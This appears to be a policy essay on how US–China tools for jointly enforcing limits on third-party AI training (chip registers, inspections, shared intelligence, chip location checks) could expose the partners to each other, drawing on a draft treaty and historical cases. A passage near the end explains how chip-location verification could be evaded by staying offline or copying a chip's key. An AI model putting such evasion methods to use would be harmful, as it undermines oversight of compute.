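# How tools for joint US–China AI enforcement could threaten the partners themselves

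## Joint enforcement and the security dilemma

Joint enforcement means two rival powers acting together to stop artificial intelligence (AI) projects run by third parties, which may be states, companies or armed groups. The United States and China are the usual candidates because their laboratories build the great majority of the strongest AI models and they host the most powerful AI computing clusters. The idea appeals to people who think that nobody can yet build the most capable AI systems safely, and who doubt that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would achieve much if a third country could keep building them.

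A government that wants to stop an AI project abroad must first find the project's computers. It can then try to cut off their supply of parts, hack them or, as a last resort, bomb them. All of these abilities would also be useful against the other partner, and each partner would acquire them while the other remained one of its main military concerns. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe.

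### Why two countries might not be enough

One of the fullest proposals for joint enforcement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization whose staff fear that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Its parties would promise not to develop artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity.

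Scher and colleagues base their case for extending a halt beyond the United States and China on lead times. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about anyone else, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates, from 2025, are of how long others would need to reach the frontier of that time, and they concede that nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

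Most arms agreements can work without every country. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, probably kept the number of nuclear states down even though India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues reject that standard for superintelligence because they consider a single one, built by any outsider, comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Anyone who accepts that premise needs a plan for even the last holdout. Those who think the danger is smaller, or who expect a lagging country short of chips to fall further behind, could settle for a two-country limit and use the extra years it provides.

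According to the paper, nearly all states would join because of the two sponsors' influence, the offer of access to AI infrastructure and the threat of sanctions. The coercive tools are for any remaining holdouts, which might be one hostile government or a hidden laboratory inside a member state.

A milder argument for cooperation concerns terrorists and criminals. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese scholars, Kyle Chan points out that anyone can use a frontier model for a few hundred dollars, and that malicious groups will look for whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. Chan proposes common safety guidelines, shared information about known abusers and an emergency line between the two capitals, none of which should alarm either partner much.

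Michael O'Hanlon, in the same collection, expects AI to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, since computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear weapons easier to count. Scher and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of training, the stage at which a developer creates a model, because it needs thousands of costly, specialised chips that can be found. Both can be right, since training a new frontier model takes an industrial building and a great deal of electricity, while running an existing model leaves few traces. Enforcement backed by force therefore makes sense mainly against the sites where frontier models are trained.

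### Chips, data centres and the draft agreement

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips. To train a model, developers run many chips together while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, the draft's standard unit, does about 989 trillion FLOP a second, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running a finished model for users (inference) takes the same chips. A data centre houses the chips, along with their power supply, cooling and the cables that let thousands of them work as one machine.

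The draft agreement would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and would have to accept monitoring, while those using less would face no such requirements. The ceiling is low enough to rule out training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as much compute by the proposal's figures.

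To enforce the ceiling, any linked group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility. The threshold is low so that a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would take years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed and would need two years, or four years at half speed, which is closer to practice. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, also at half speed, would get there in under two and a half days. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on tracking down the chips that people already own as well as registering new ones. They worry about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which registering new chips does not reduce.

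Better algorithms reduce these margins. The computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year, so the smallest cluster that inspectors need to monitor would shrink at the same rate. The draft agreement therefore restricts research too. If some research continued despite the ban, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters, and the surveillance needed for joint enforcement would have to become more intrusive just to stay as effective.

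Two bodies would run the agreement, an Executive Council and a technical body. The Council starts with the United States and China as members and may admit others later. It sets policy, approves inspections of suspected sites and appoints the head of the technical body, which coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the technical rules. Council decisions need consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's actions. In an emergency, the technical body's head can change certain limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

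The United States and China would still do much of the verification and enforcement in parallel, however, each with its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement so that each country could satisfy itself that the other was complying while giving up as little autonomy as possible. The drawback is that a veto in the Council would not by itself stop the other member from using its own satellites or missiles.

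Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They would also use national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, which the draft defines to include cyber capabilities. Export controls would keep chips and chip-making machines away from states outside the agreement, which could not lawfully own any of the relevant hardware. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored facilities. Later, tamper-resistant functions in the chips would do some of the inspectors' work, if engineers can make them work. If a forbidden AI project continued anyway, members would move from diplomacy and sanctions to protective actions, the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or attack meant to stop such a project.

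Every member would also promise to assist, or at least not to impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-member states. Members would presume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, whatever its owner claims, so enforcers would not have to prove motive. This presumption would apply to the two sponsors as well.

All of this is one institute's proposal. Scher and colleagues write that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist, and they append a staged plan that begins with transparency and confidence-building. They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that some of the mechanisms could serve authoritarian ends, though they think an unrestrained race carries a greater risk of authoritarian misuse.

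### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to trade. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke then of best practices for keeping AI models from non-state actors, which is the closest either side has come to naming third parties as a common problem.

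The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "AI") and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. The next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

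Trump's public position that week was much colder. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Potential third parties were also wary. Pakistan warned the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not be used to deny technology to others. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, so China would risk disappointing fellow members if it joined the United States in policing AI.

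The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent said afterwards that both men had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that neither side had explained how this would work.

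Competition continued alongside the talks. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

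The two governments have not agreed on joint enforcement. Their announcements contain no limit on training, no plan to search for third parties' chips and no commitment to act against anyone's data centre. They do have some ordinary police cooperation, which is very different from raiding another state's laboratory. Xi said in Shenzhen that joint work on narcotics, illegal migration and online fraud had brought results.

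MacCarthy and Schonander think even conventional arms control is too much to ask for now. They would have officials exchange testing methods and safety techniques without bargaining. They reject mutual constraints on capabilities, as well as analyst Paul Triolo's more modest suggestion that the governments define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, likewise judge that neither country is ready to slow down, though they see plenty to discuss.

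Chinese scholars are no more ambitious. Sun Chenghao's essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University, names verification and a persistent lack of strategic trust as obstacles on military questions. Sun adds that cooperation should not create a "G2", a world managed by two powers, which an Executive Council with two members would somewhat resemble.

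### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz reasoned that groups with no authority above them gather power because they have to worry that others will attack or dominate them. Their neighbours cannot be sure what the power is for, so they prepare for the worst and gather power too. Everybody may end up less safe, although nobody wanted a fight. Before 1914, for example, Britain needed a fleet that could protect its food imports, but a fleet of that size could also block German trade, whatever the Admiralty intended.

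Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), asked why this spiral is sometimes vicious and sometimes mild. He modeled the problem as a game in which two states each choose either to show restraint or to take advantage of the other. Restraint becomes more likely when mutual restraint brings large benefits, exploiting the other side brings little, each side expects the other to keep the bargain, and a state that shows restraint alone does not lose too much. Joint enforcement makes the last condition harder to meet, because a government that has opened its chip records to a rival would lose more from betrayal than one that had not.

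In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. As a rough test, Jervis suggested asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. This is easy with a fortress, which cannot be used to invade, but harder with a tank division, which can be used to attack or defend. Jervis combines the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

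| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | The most dangerous world. A state protects itself with the same forces that threaten its neighbours, and striking first pays. | The dilemma persists but is milder. A state can make itself safe without making its neighbour equally unsafe. |
| **Offence and defence look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful by what they buy, and they get some warning of attack. Aggression still pays. | The safest world. Peaceful states buy defences, and these alarm nobody. |

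Beliefs about these variables can matter more than the facts. In 1914, Europe's general staffs expected attackers to win quickly and mobilised accordingly, but trench warfare then showed that defenders had the advantage.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe sort technologies with both civilian and military uses by how easily an outsider can distinguish the two uses, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating, but close inspection of a deeply integrated technology exposes commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe expect cooperation to be hardest when both conditions hold, because any inspection thorough enough to detect violations would reveal too much for a government to permit.

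AI chips meet both conditions. The same H100 can train a forbidden model one week and process customers' queries the next, and inspectors under the draft agreement would first try to tell these two uses apart. Scher and colleagues want the inspectors on site because they doubt that anything less would be robust with current technology.

### When the tool is meant for somebody else

Herz and Jervis were mostly thinking of states that arm in response to each other. In joint enforcement, the two partners agree on a third party as the target. At first sight, this should ease the dilemma. China has less need to guess what an American capability is for if it has approved that capability for use against a hidden data centre in another country.

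But many of these tools are offensive from the start. Nobody would see a tool for wrecking a data centre as defensive, so only its stated target can reassure a partner, and the target is easier to change than the weapon. Jervis pointed out that a state which is sure of another's goodwill today must still reckon with new leaders and new circumstances. A partner in joint enforcement would likewise have to judge what the tool could do as well as what its owner says it is for. Jervis also allowed that a peaceful state may need offensive forces because of commitments to third countries, and will then resemble an aggressor. He treated this as an exception, but joint enforcement would make it normal for both partners.

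Third parties' AI projects would look much like the partners' own, with similar chips in similar buildings that depend on similar cooling and software. This makes capability harder to judge, because a method that works against one works in principle against the other. In practice a great power also has air defences, counter-intelligence services and nuclear weapons, so a tool barely good enough for a weakly defended site might achieve little against it. How much the partners alarm each other therefore depends on the best-defended third party they want to be able to stop. Modest tools are enough to shut down a smuggler's warehouse, but tools that can stop a well-armed state could give each partner reason to worry about the other.

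Verification makes it even harder to separate tools for enforcement from tools that threaten a partner. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would watch each other as well as everyone else, so each would consent to having some of the tools used to monitor it from the start. A satellite image that confirms a Chinese data centre's compliance would also be useful for planning a strike on it.

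The United States and China already spy on each other, intrude on each other's networks and hold weapons that could reach each other's data centres. Some strategists even expect rivals to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, an idea known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The added exposure from joint tools is the harm a partner could suffer from them beyond what its rival could already do without them. A joint tool that only repeats what a rival could already do alone therefore changes little, and counting all of American striking power as a risk of the partnership would badly overstate the danger. Joint tools can still increase exposure, though, because a verified list of sites is more useful to an attacker than a set of good guesses.

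The term "security dilemma" may not fit this case. Strictly, it describes two states that want only to be safe and misread each other. Bessent's remarks in November suggest that the US government also wants to stay ahead, and nothing suggests that Beijing is indifferent to the race. If one partner might really want to exploit the tool, the other's fear is not a misunderstanding that more dialogue could resolve, and reassurance has to come from limits on what the tool can do.

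One question for every tool of joint enforcement is whether its owner can point it at the partner without visible change. Operators can redirect a satellite or intrusion software from a desk, while a fleet takes days or weeks to move and others can watch it go. This question adapts Jervis's test of whether states can tell offence from defence, applying it to targets instead of weapons.

A partner that notices a tool being turned against it benefits only if it can still respond, for example by moving its chips, cutting a connection or threatening to retaliate. A fast tool in plain view can therefore leave the partner less time to act than a slow one that is half hidden.

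How much a joint enforcement tool adds to a partner's exposure depends on what its rival could do before the tool existed. The added exposure may differ between the partners, because one may already be able to do alone what the other could do only with the partnership's help.

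## Surveillance and shared intelligence

American and Chinese intelligence services probably already know where most of each other's big data centres are. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and that a capable service could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Each partner would therefore learn little new from a shared register about the other's largest sites, but much more about the smaller ones, some of which may serve armies or intelligence agencies. At every site, inspectors would also learn things that satellites cannot photograph.

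### What enforcers would have to watch

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a cheater may not need a conspicuous building. Inspectors would still have to visit the sites that house the chips. Under the draft agreement, they would also measure power, heat and network traffic and interview researchers, and each kind of observation can be used for something other than verification.

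| What inspectors observe | What it shows about compliance | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production, sales and installation | Whether chips have gone missing | How much computing power the partner has and how fast it could replace losses |
| Buildings and their contents | Whether the declared chips are really there | The layout, the guards and which halls matter most |
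| Power use and heat | Whether the chips are idle or working hard | Which power lines and cooling plant the site cannot do without |
| Network traffic | Whether chips exchange data at the rate training needs | Which other sites, including military ones, depend on this one |
| Researchers' work and employment | Whether forbidden research continues | Which people the partner could least afford to lose |

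Researchers may be the most sensitive subject of this surveillance. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think that only some hundreds are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview such people, though the interviewees' home government could sit in. A foreign intelligence service would normally spend years trying to arrange such meetings. The officials would also place auditors in high-risk organisations. Members would have to offer asylum and safe passage to whistleblowers, which could expose a secret project but would also give each partner a lawful way to take in the other's scientists.

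### From register to target list

Someone planning to destroy a country's AI capacity has to find the sites, decide which ones matter, work out what to hit at each, and check afterwards whether the attack succeeded. A register supplies the addresses and chip counts. Power and cooling measurements point to the weak parts of each site. As long as inspectors stayed, monitoring would also show where the surviving chips went.

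The draft agreement might also require owners of small clusters to move their chips into larger monitored facilities, which would leave an attacker fewer places to hit. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it would make disabling the chips of a member that kept violating the agreement easier. They add that attackers could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage. All of this would apply equally to American and Chinese data centres.

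Some exposure might be useful. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), suggests that a country could reassure its rivals by leaving its AI infrastructure open to attack, since they could then punish it if it misbehaved. Mueller doubts that this would be easy for the United States, whose AI industry is large, redundant and privately owned. The rivals would also have to believe that the punishment would hurt enough to deter misbehavior. A register that exposed one partner much more than the other would reassure only the less exposed partner.

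### When no amount of inspection will do

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that arms control fails partly because letting another state verify compliance may show it too much. The paper finds the usual explanation, that states expect each other to cheat, incomplete because a state can always prove its honesty by letting the other side look.

In their model, state B may secretly build arms, and state A may respond by attacking or by arming in turn. Any deal has to meet two conditions. The first, the transparency requirement, is that A must be likely enough to catch B that cheating does not pay. In slightly simplified notation, B complies if

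δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that B's secret effort succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which A can use to reward B for complying. G is B's gain from having the new arms, compared with what it would get if A caught and punished it. B invests k in the effort, and δ, a number below one, discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, weighted by the chance that A finds out, either by detecting the effort or by seeing the finished weapons. The right side is the temptation to cheat. A bigger temptation calls for a higher τ, which usually means more intrusive inspection.

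The second condition, the security requirement, is that A must not learn so much from inspections that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose the matters in dispute are worth 10 to the two states together, and B could get 4 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. A deal must then give B at least 4, which leaves at most 6 for A. If A expects to get 5 from a war, it will keep a deal that gives it 6. But if the inspectors' findings lead A to expect 7 from a war, no division of the 10 satisfies both states.

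The first condition sets a minimum for τ and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, every level of inspection is too loose for A or too revealing for B, and no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without the second condition, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

An arms agreement needs more monitoring when the banned item is small, quick to make or easy to pass off as civilian, but states will accept less monitoring when it could expose other secrets kept in the same place. Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch it in the dockyard. Aircraft were harder to limit this way because a civilian factory could switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but the British Admiralty feared that inspections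 would reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down. France might then have stopped believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

AI chips are like the aircraft in this respect. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose common standards that keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, instead of limits on AI itself.

Large training sites may be an easier case than AI in general because there are few of them and companies own most of them, much as civilian operators run nuclear reactors. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but left out the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman point out that easy access to those bases could have given the United States targets for a later war. The draft agreement makes a similar compromise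 by using more automated monitoring and allowing fewer foreign visitors at sensitive data centres, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at those sites.

How much monitoring the partners need also depends on what they believe about superintelligence. If both governments accept that building it would probably kill everyone, G is small or negative and modest inspections would be enough. If one government expects to control superintelligence, it would see an enormous prize in building it, and its partner would want to inspect almost everywhere. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot reliably tell which belief a government holds.

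The two countries would give up unequal amounts of information. Coe and Vaynman find that closed states lose more from the same inspection because outsiders know less about them to begin with. American companies and newspapers already publish a good deal about American data centres, so Washington would probably learn more from a register than Beijing would. China might gain more from access to American technology.

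### Who would receive the information

Article X of the draft agreement, on intelligence and inspections, would require the technical body to give both sponsors everything it received or produced, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The body could not filter or withhold any of it. This sharing is meant to support the sponsors' separate verification efforts.

Other provisions require the technical body to guard commercial and state secrets, and inspectors to pass on only what is relevant. But once a camera or an inspector has recorded something for the technical body, it goes to both governments. Secrets therefore have to be protected at the point of collection, for example by an information barrier, which measures something secret but releases only an agreed answer. A Japanese or French company that opened its data centre to the technical body would in effect be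 opening it to American and Chinese intelligence.

The rule also affects what the partners would volunteer. If the United States reported a hidden cluster in a third country and attached a satellite photograph, the technical body would have to pass the photograph to China. Chinese analysts could work out from it how much detail American satellites capture, and from a series of photographs how often they pass overhead. An intercepted message would be worse, because it would show which communications the Americans can read. Intelligence services usually forbid anyone to pass on shared material without the originator's permission. Scher and colleagues mention this practice as a precedent for protecting secrets, but it is incompatible with the unfiltered transfer to Washington and Beijing. An American agency would probably submit its conclusion without the evidence, and China would have to take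 it on trust.

Questions about suspected sites would also reveal what each government knows. Suppose China had five undeclared sites and the United States asked about four of them. Beijing would learn that the United States had missed the fifth, and could study what had kept it hidden. Formal challenge inspections would carry the same risk. A member could face up to 20 a year, but each would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the accusing government would have to show the accused government enough evidence to win its consent.

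Article X also encourages, but does not require, members to help detect dangerous AI work in countries outside the agreement and to support each other's national technical means there. A partner might host an antenna, share recordings or agree which satellite covers which region. If they divided up regions, each side would learn where the other was not looking. A satellite that searches a third country may also pass over the partner on the same orbit, and its operators could photograph the partner with the same camera.

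### UNSCOM in Iraq

In 1991 the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Time, the commission had no intelligence section of its own and relied on what governments lent it. The US Air Force provided a U-2 spy plane with its crew, and at least 40 other countries contributed in some way. Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

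The organisations that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone listening to them to find weapons would also hear how he was protected. UNSCOM began listening in February 1996, with American equipment and British and Israeli help (Lynch, 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*). At first the inspectors used commercial receivers, and the intercepts were carried by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). Scott Ritter, who led the effort, told Lynch that his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety.

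By Ritter's account, the United States pushed the British and Israelis out in March 1998 and took control in April. By July the system was largely automatic, and the Americans could listen from outside Iraq. Ritter said that UNSCOM had received no briefings from it by the time he resigned in August. Clinton administration officials, however, said they had given UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the intelligence relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Butler denied having handed the operation over. Even by the official account, the United States learned more from UNSCOM's own surveillance than UNSCOM did.

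A separate operation was unrelated to disarmament. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. They hid antennas in it that picked up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to the Washington Post report that Springer summarises in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all said they had known nothing about the operation.

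In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. They hit the Special Security Organisation, which UNSCOM had been investigating, and the home of the man who ran both the concealment effort and Saddam's protection. Lynch thought it unclear whether the intercepts had guided the bombing, but Vest and Madsen (1999) wrote that the United States had taken over the intelligence work largely to prepare for future bombing. Ritter also claimed that nine CIA officials were with an inspection team during a coup attempt in June 1996, although CBS News noted a report that he did not prove all his claims.

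According to a Washington Post report reproduced by the Institute for Public Accuracy, Annan was deeply alarmed, and people close to him revealed the story in January 1999. The administration confirmed the first operation and argued that UN resolutions called on members to assist the inspectors. Russia demanded that the Council abolish UNSCOM. The scandal also suited Russia, France and China because they were already pressing for an end to sanctions, with monitoring to prevent rearmament. Vest and Madsen write that France and Russia had also used inspectors as spies.

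UNSCOM's inspections had stopped before the revelations that Vest and Madsen blame for its end. Iraq had barred inspectors in August 1998 and monitors in October, and the remaining staff left just before the bombing. The revelations mainly made it very hard to send UNSCOM back.

A UN panel recommended in March 1999 that inspectors be UN employees where possible, rather than experts on loan from governments, and that monitoring be, if anything, more intrusive. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff were international civil servants. The Washington Institute observed that the Council would be much more involved in managing UNMOVIC and would supervise its chairman more closely. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors, whereas Article X would send it back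 to the two most powerful members.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how a state that protects secrets unrelated to an agreement can appear to be violating it. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections, nearly always to protect Saddam's palaces and security services. Captured recordings show officials discussing whether an inspectors' request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had been safe for Iraq. This seems too strong, since the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam and might not have settled for disarmament. Still, a partner that kept inspectors out of a military data centre to protect its codes would look much like one that was hiding a training run.

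### The listening posts in Xinjiang

The United States and China have shared intelligence against a third party before. In 1979, because of the Iranian revolution, the United States lost two stations in northern Iran that monitored Soviet missile tests. The mountains of Xinjiang, in western China, were a good alternative site. During a trip to Washington that January, China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, visited CIA headquarters at night and agreed with the agency's director to build stations together, according to NPR Illinois' *Shared secrets* (2022). U.S. News & World Report's *Spying on Russia, With China's Help* (1981) reported that Deng told visiting senators in April that China was willing to help.

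American military aircraft flew the equipment to Beijing, where about two dozen technicians from the National Security Agency trained Chinese staff to use it. The CIA and Chinese military intelligence ran the project jointly. Chinese technicians operated the stations, and Americans came only occasionally for maintenance, according to Time. The stations were at Qitai and Korla. The New York Times (1981) placed the two main Soviet test bases about 300 and 500 miles beyond the Chinese border. Both countries received the data, which covered new missiles, their accuracy and the number of warheads they carried. The United States also wanted to check whether Moscow was keeping its arms control promises.

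Both sides took risks. The Americans gave advanced equipment and training to an army they had regarded as an enemy for two decades, and China could have closed the stations at any time. China let a foreign intelligence service into a sensitive border region and might have provoked the Soviet Union. American officials also feared that publicity would embarrass Chinese leaders and endanger further cooperation. The press revealed the stations in June 1981, and the two governments continued to cooperate.

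The United States and China spied on each other even as they shared intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Acquiesced in China Spying, Record Shows* reports that China was trying to obtain nuclear secrets from Los Alamos while the State Department still classed it as a "friendly, nonaligned country". Lardner and Smith's *Intelligence Ties Endure Despite U.S.-China Strain* (1989) reported in June 1989 that cooperation had continued after the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square that month. That summer, army trucks were still leaving Qitai every two weeks with tapes bound for analysts in New Mexico, according to ThePrint's *How CIA & Chinese PLA joined hands in secret Cold War op* (2022). The partnership lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed two years later.

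### Why one arrangement lasted

The antennas in Xinjiang collected signals from Soviet test ranges, so neither partner learned much about the other from them. Neither had to open its own missile programme to the other. Operators could not have used the stations to spy on the United States, whose test ranges were thousands of miles away, although China could use its new skills elsewhere. UNSCOM's receivers, by contrast, were in the capital of the country they monitored, where the same radio traffic carried information about both hidden weapons and the president's bodyguards.

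Each partner in Xinjiang could also withhold something the other needed. China provided the land and the staff, while the Americans supplied the equipment and knew how to maintain it. Both received the data, so each knew what the other was learning from the stations. In Iraq, by contrast, once the Americans had automated the eavesdropping, nobody else on the Security Council knew what it collected.

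Joint monitoring of third parties' AI projects could copy parts of this arrangement, with fixed stations that face a particular country and recordings that go to both sides. But the draft agreement would also put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's data centres, which is closer to the inspections in Iraq. Article X would send the results of both kinds of monitoring to the same intelligence services.

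The shared threat would also be weaker. Soviet missiles threatened both countries for as long as the stations ran. A hidden AI project would worry Beijing that much only if Chinese leaders shared the fear of superintelligence that motivated the draft agreement. If they did not, and the project belonged to a friendly government, China might warn that government that the Americans had found it.

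## Chip tracking, remote shut-off and export controls

Satellites and inspectors can find large data centres, but a few hundred chips fit in an ordinary office. Enforcers would find them much more easily if every chip reported its location, and could act faster if they could turn chips off remotely. To keep chips out of China, some American politicians already want them to report their location. Beijing's response gives some idea of how a government reacts when a rival proposes to track its chips.

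### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification, or checking where a chip is, usually relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip combines this number with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends back the result, which nobody could produce without the key. The server checks the result and records how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives t seconds after the server sent its question, the distance d to the chip in kilometres satisfies

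d ≤ 200,000 × t ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because indirect cable routes, network equipment and the chip's own computation all add delay. A cheat can only add more delay, so the method gives a maximum distance. The 1,000 km figure assumes the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a chip on a private radio link could be up to 1,500 km away, and a careful verifier would use that limit.

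Suppose a company has a licence to use chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is across the strait in Singapore. A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chips are at most 200 km away if the signal travels by fibre, or 300 km if it travels by radio, which rules out China. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer over fibre. But a reply after 30 milliseconds only gives investigators a reason to look further, because the chip could be in Hong Kong or still in Johor on a congested network.

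Servers in several cities can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers more than 3,200 square kilometres, about twice the area of Greater London, which is too large an area for aiming a missile. Regular checks on thousands of chips would still show which regions they were in, when they moved and when they went offline. An intelligence service looking for a hundred chips in an office could use this to work out which city to search.

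Owners can avoid the location check by keeping their chips off the internet. The rules could treat a failure to respond as a violation, but military and research clusters often have legitimate reasons to stay offline. A skilled attacker might also copy a chip's secret key to a device near the server, which could then respond in place of the chip, even if the chip were thousands of kilometres away. Chips already in use would need new software before they could be checked. Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline to install it, and suggest bundling it with essential security updates. They expect such tracking to work mainly against private individuals and groups, because a determined state could probably defeat the security of today's chips.

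Tracking software would find a smuggler's chips more readily than any the United States or China wanted to hide, so neither partner would have much to fear from it. But to track the chips of a hostile and technically capable state, engineers would have to build tracking into the hardware so firmly that no owner could remove it, including a partner that used the same chips.

### From tracking a chip to stopping it

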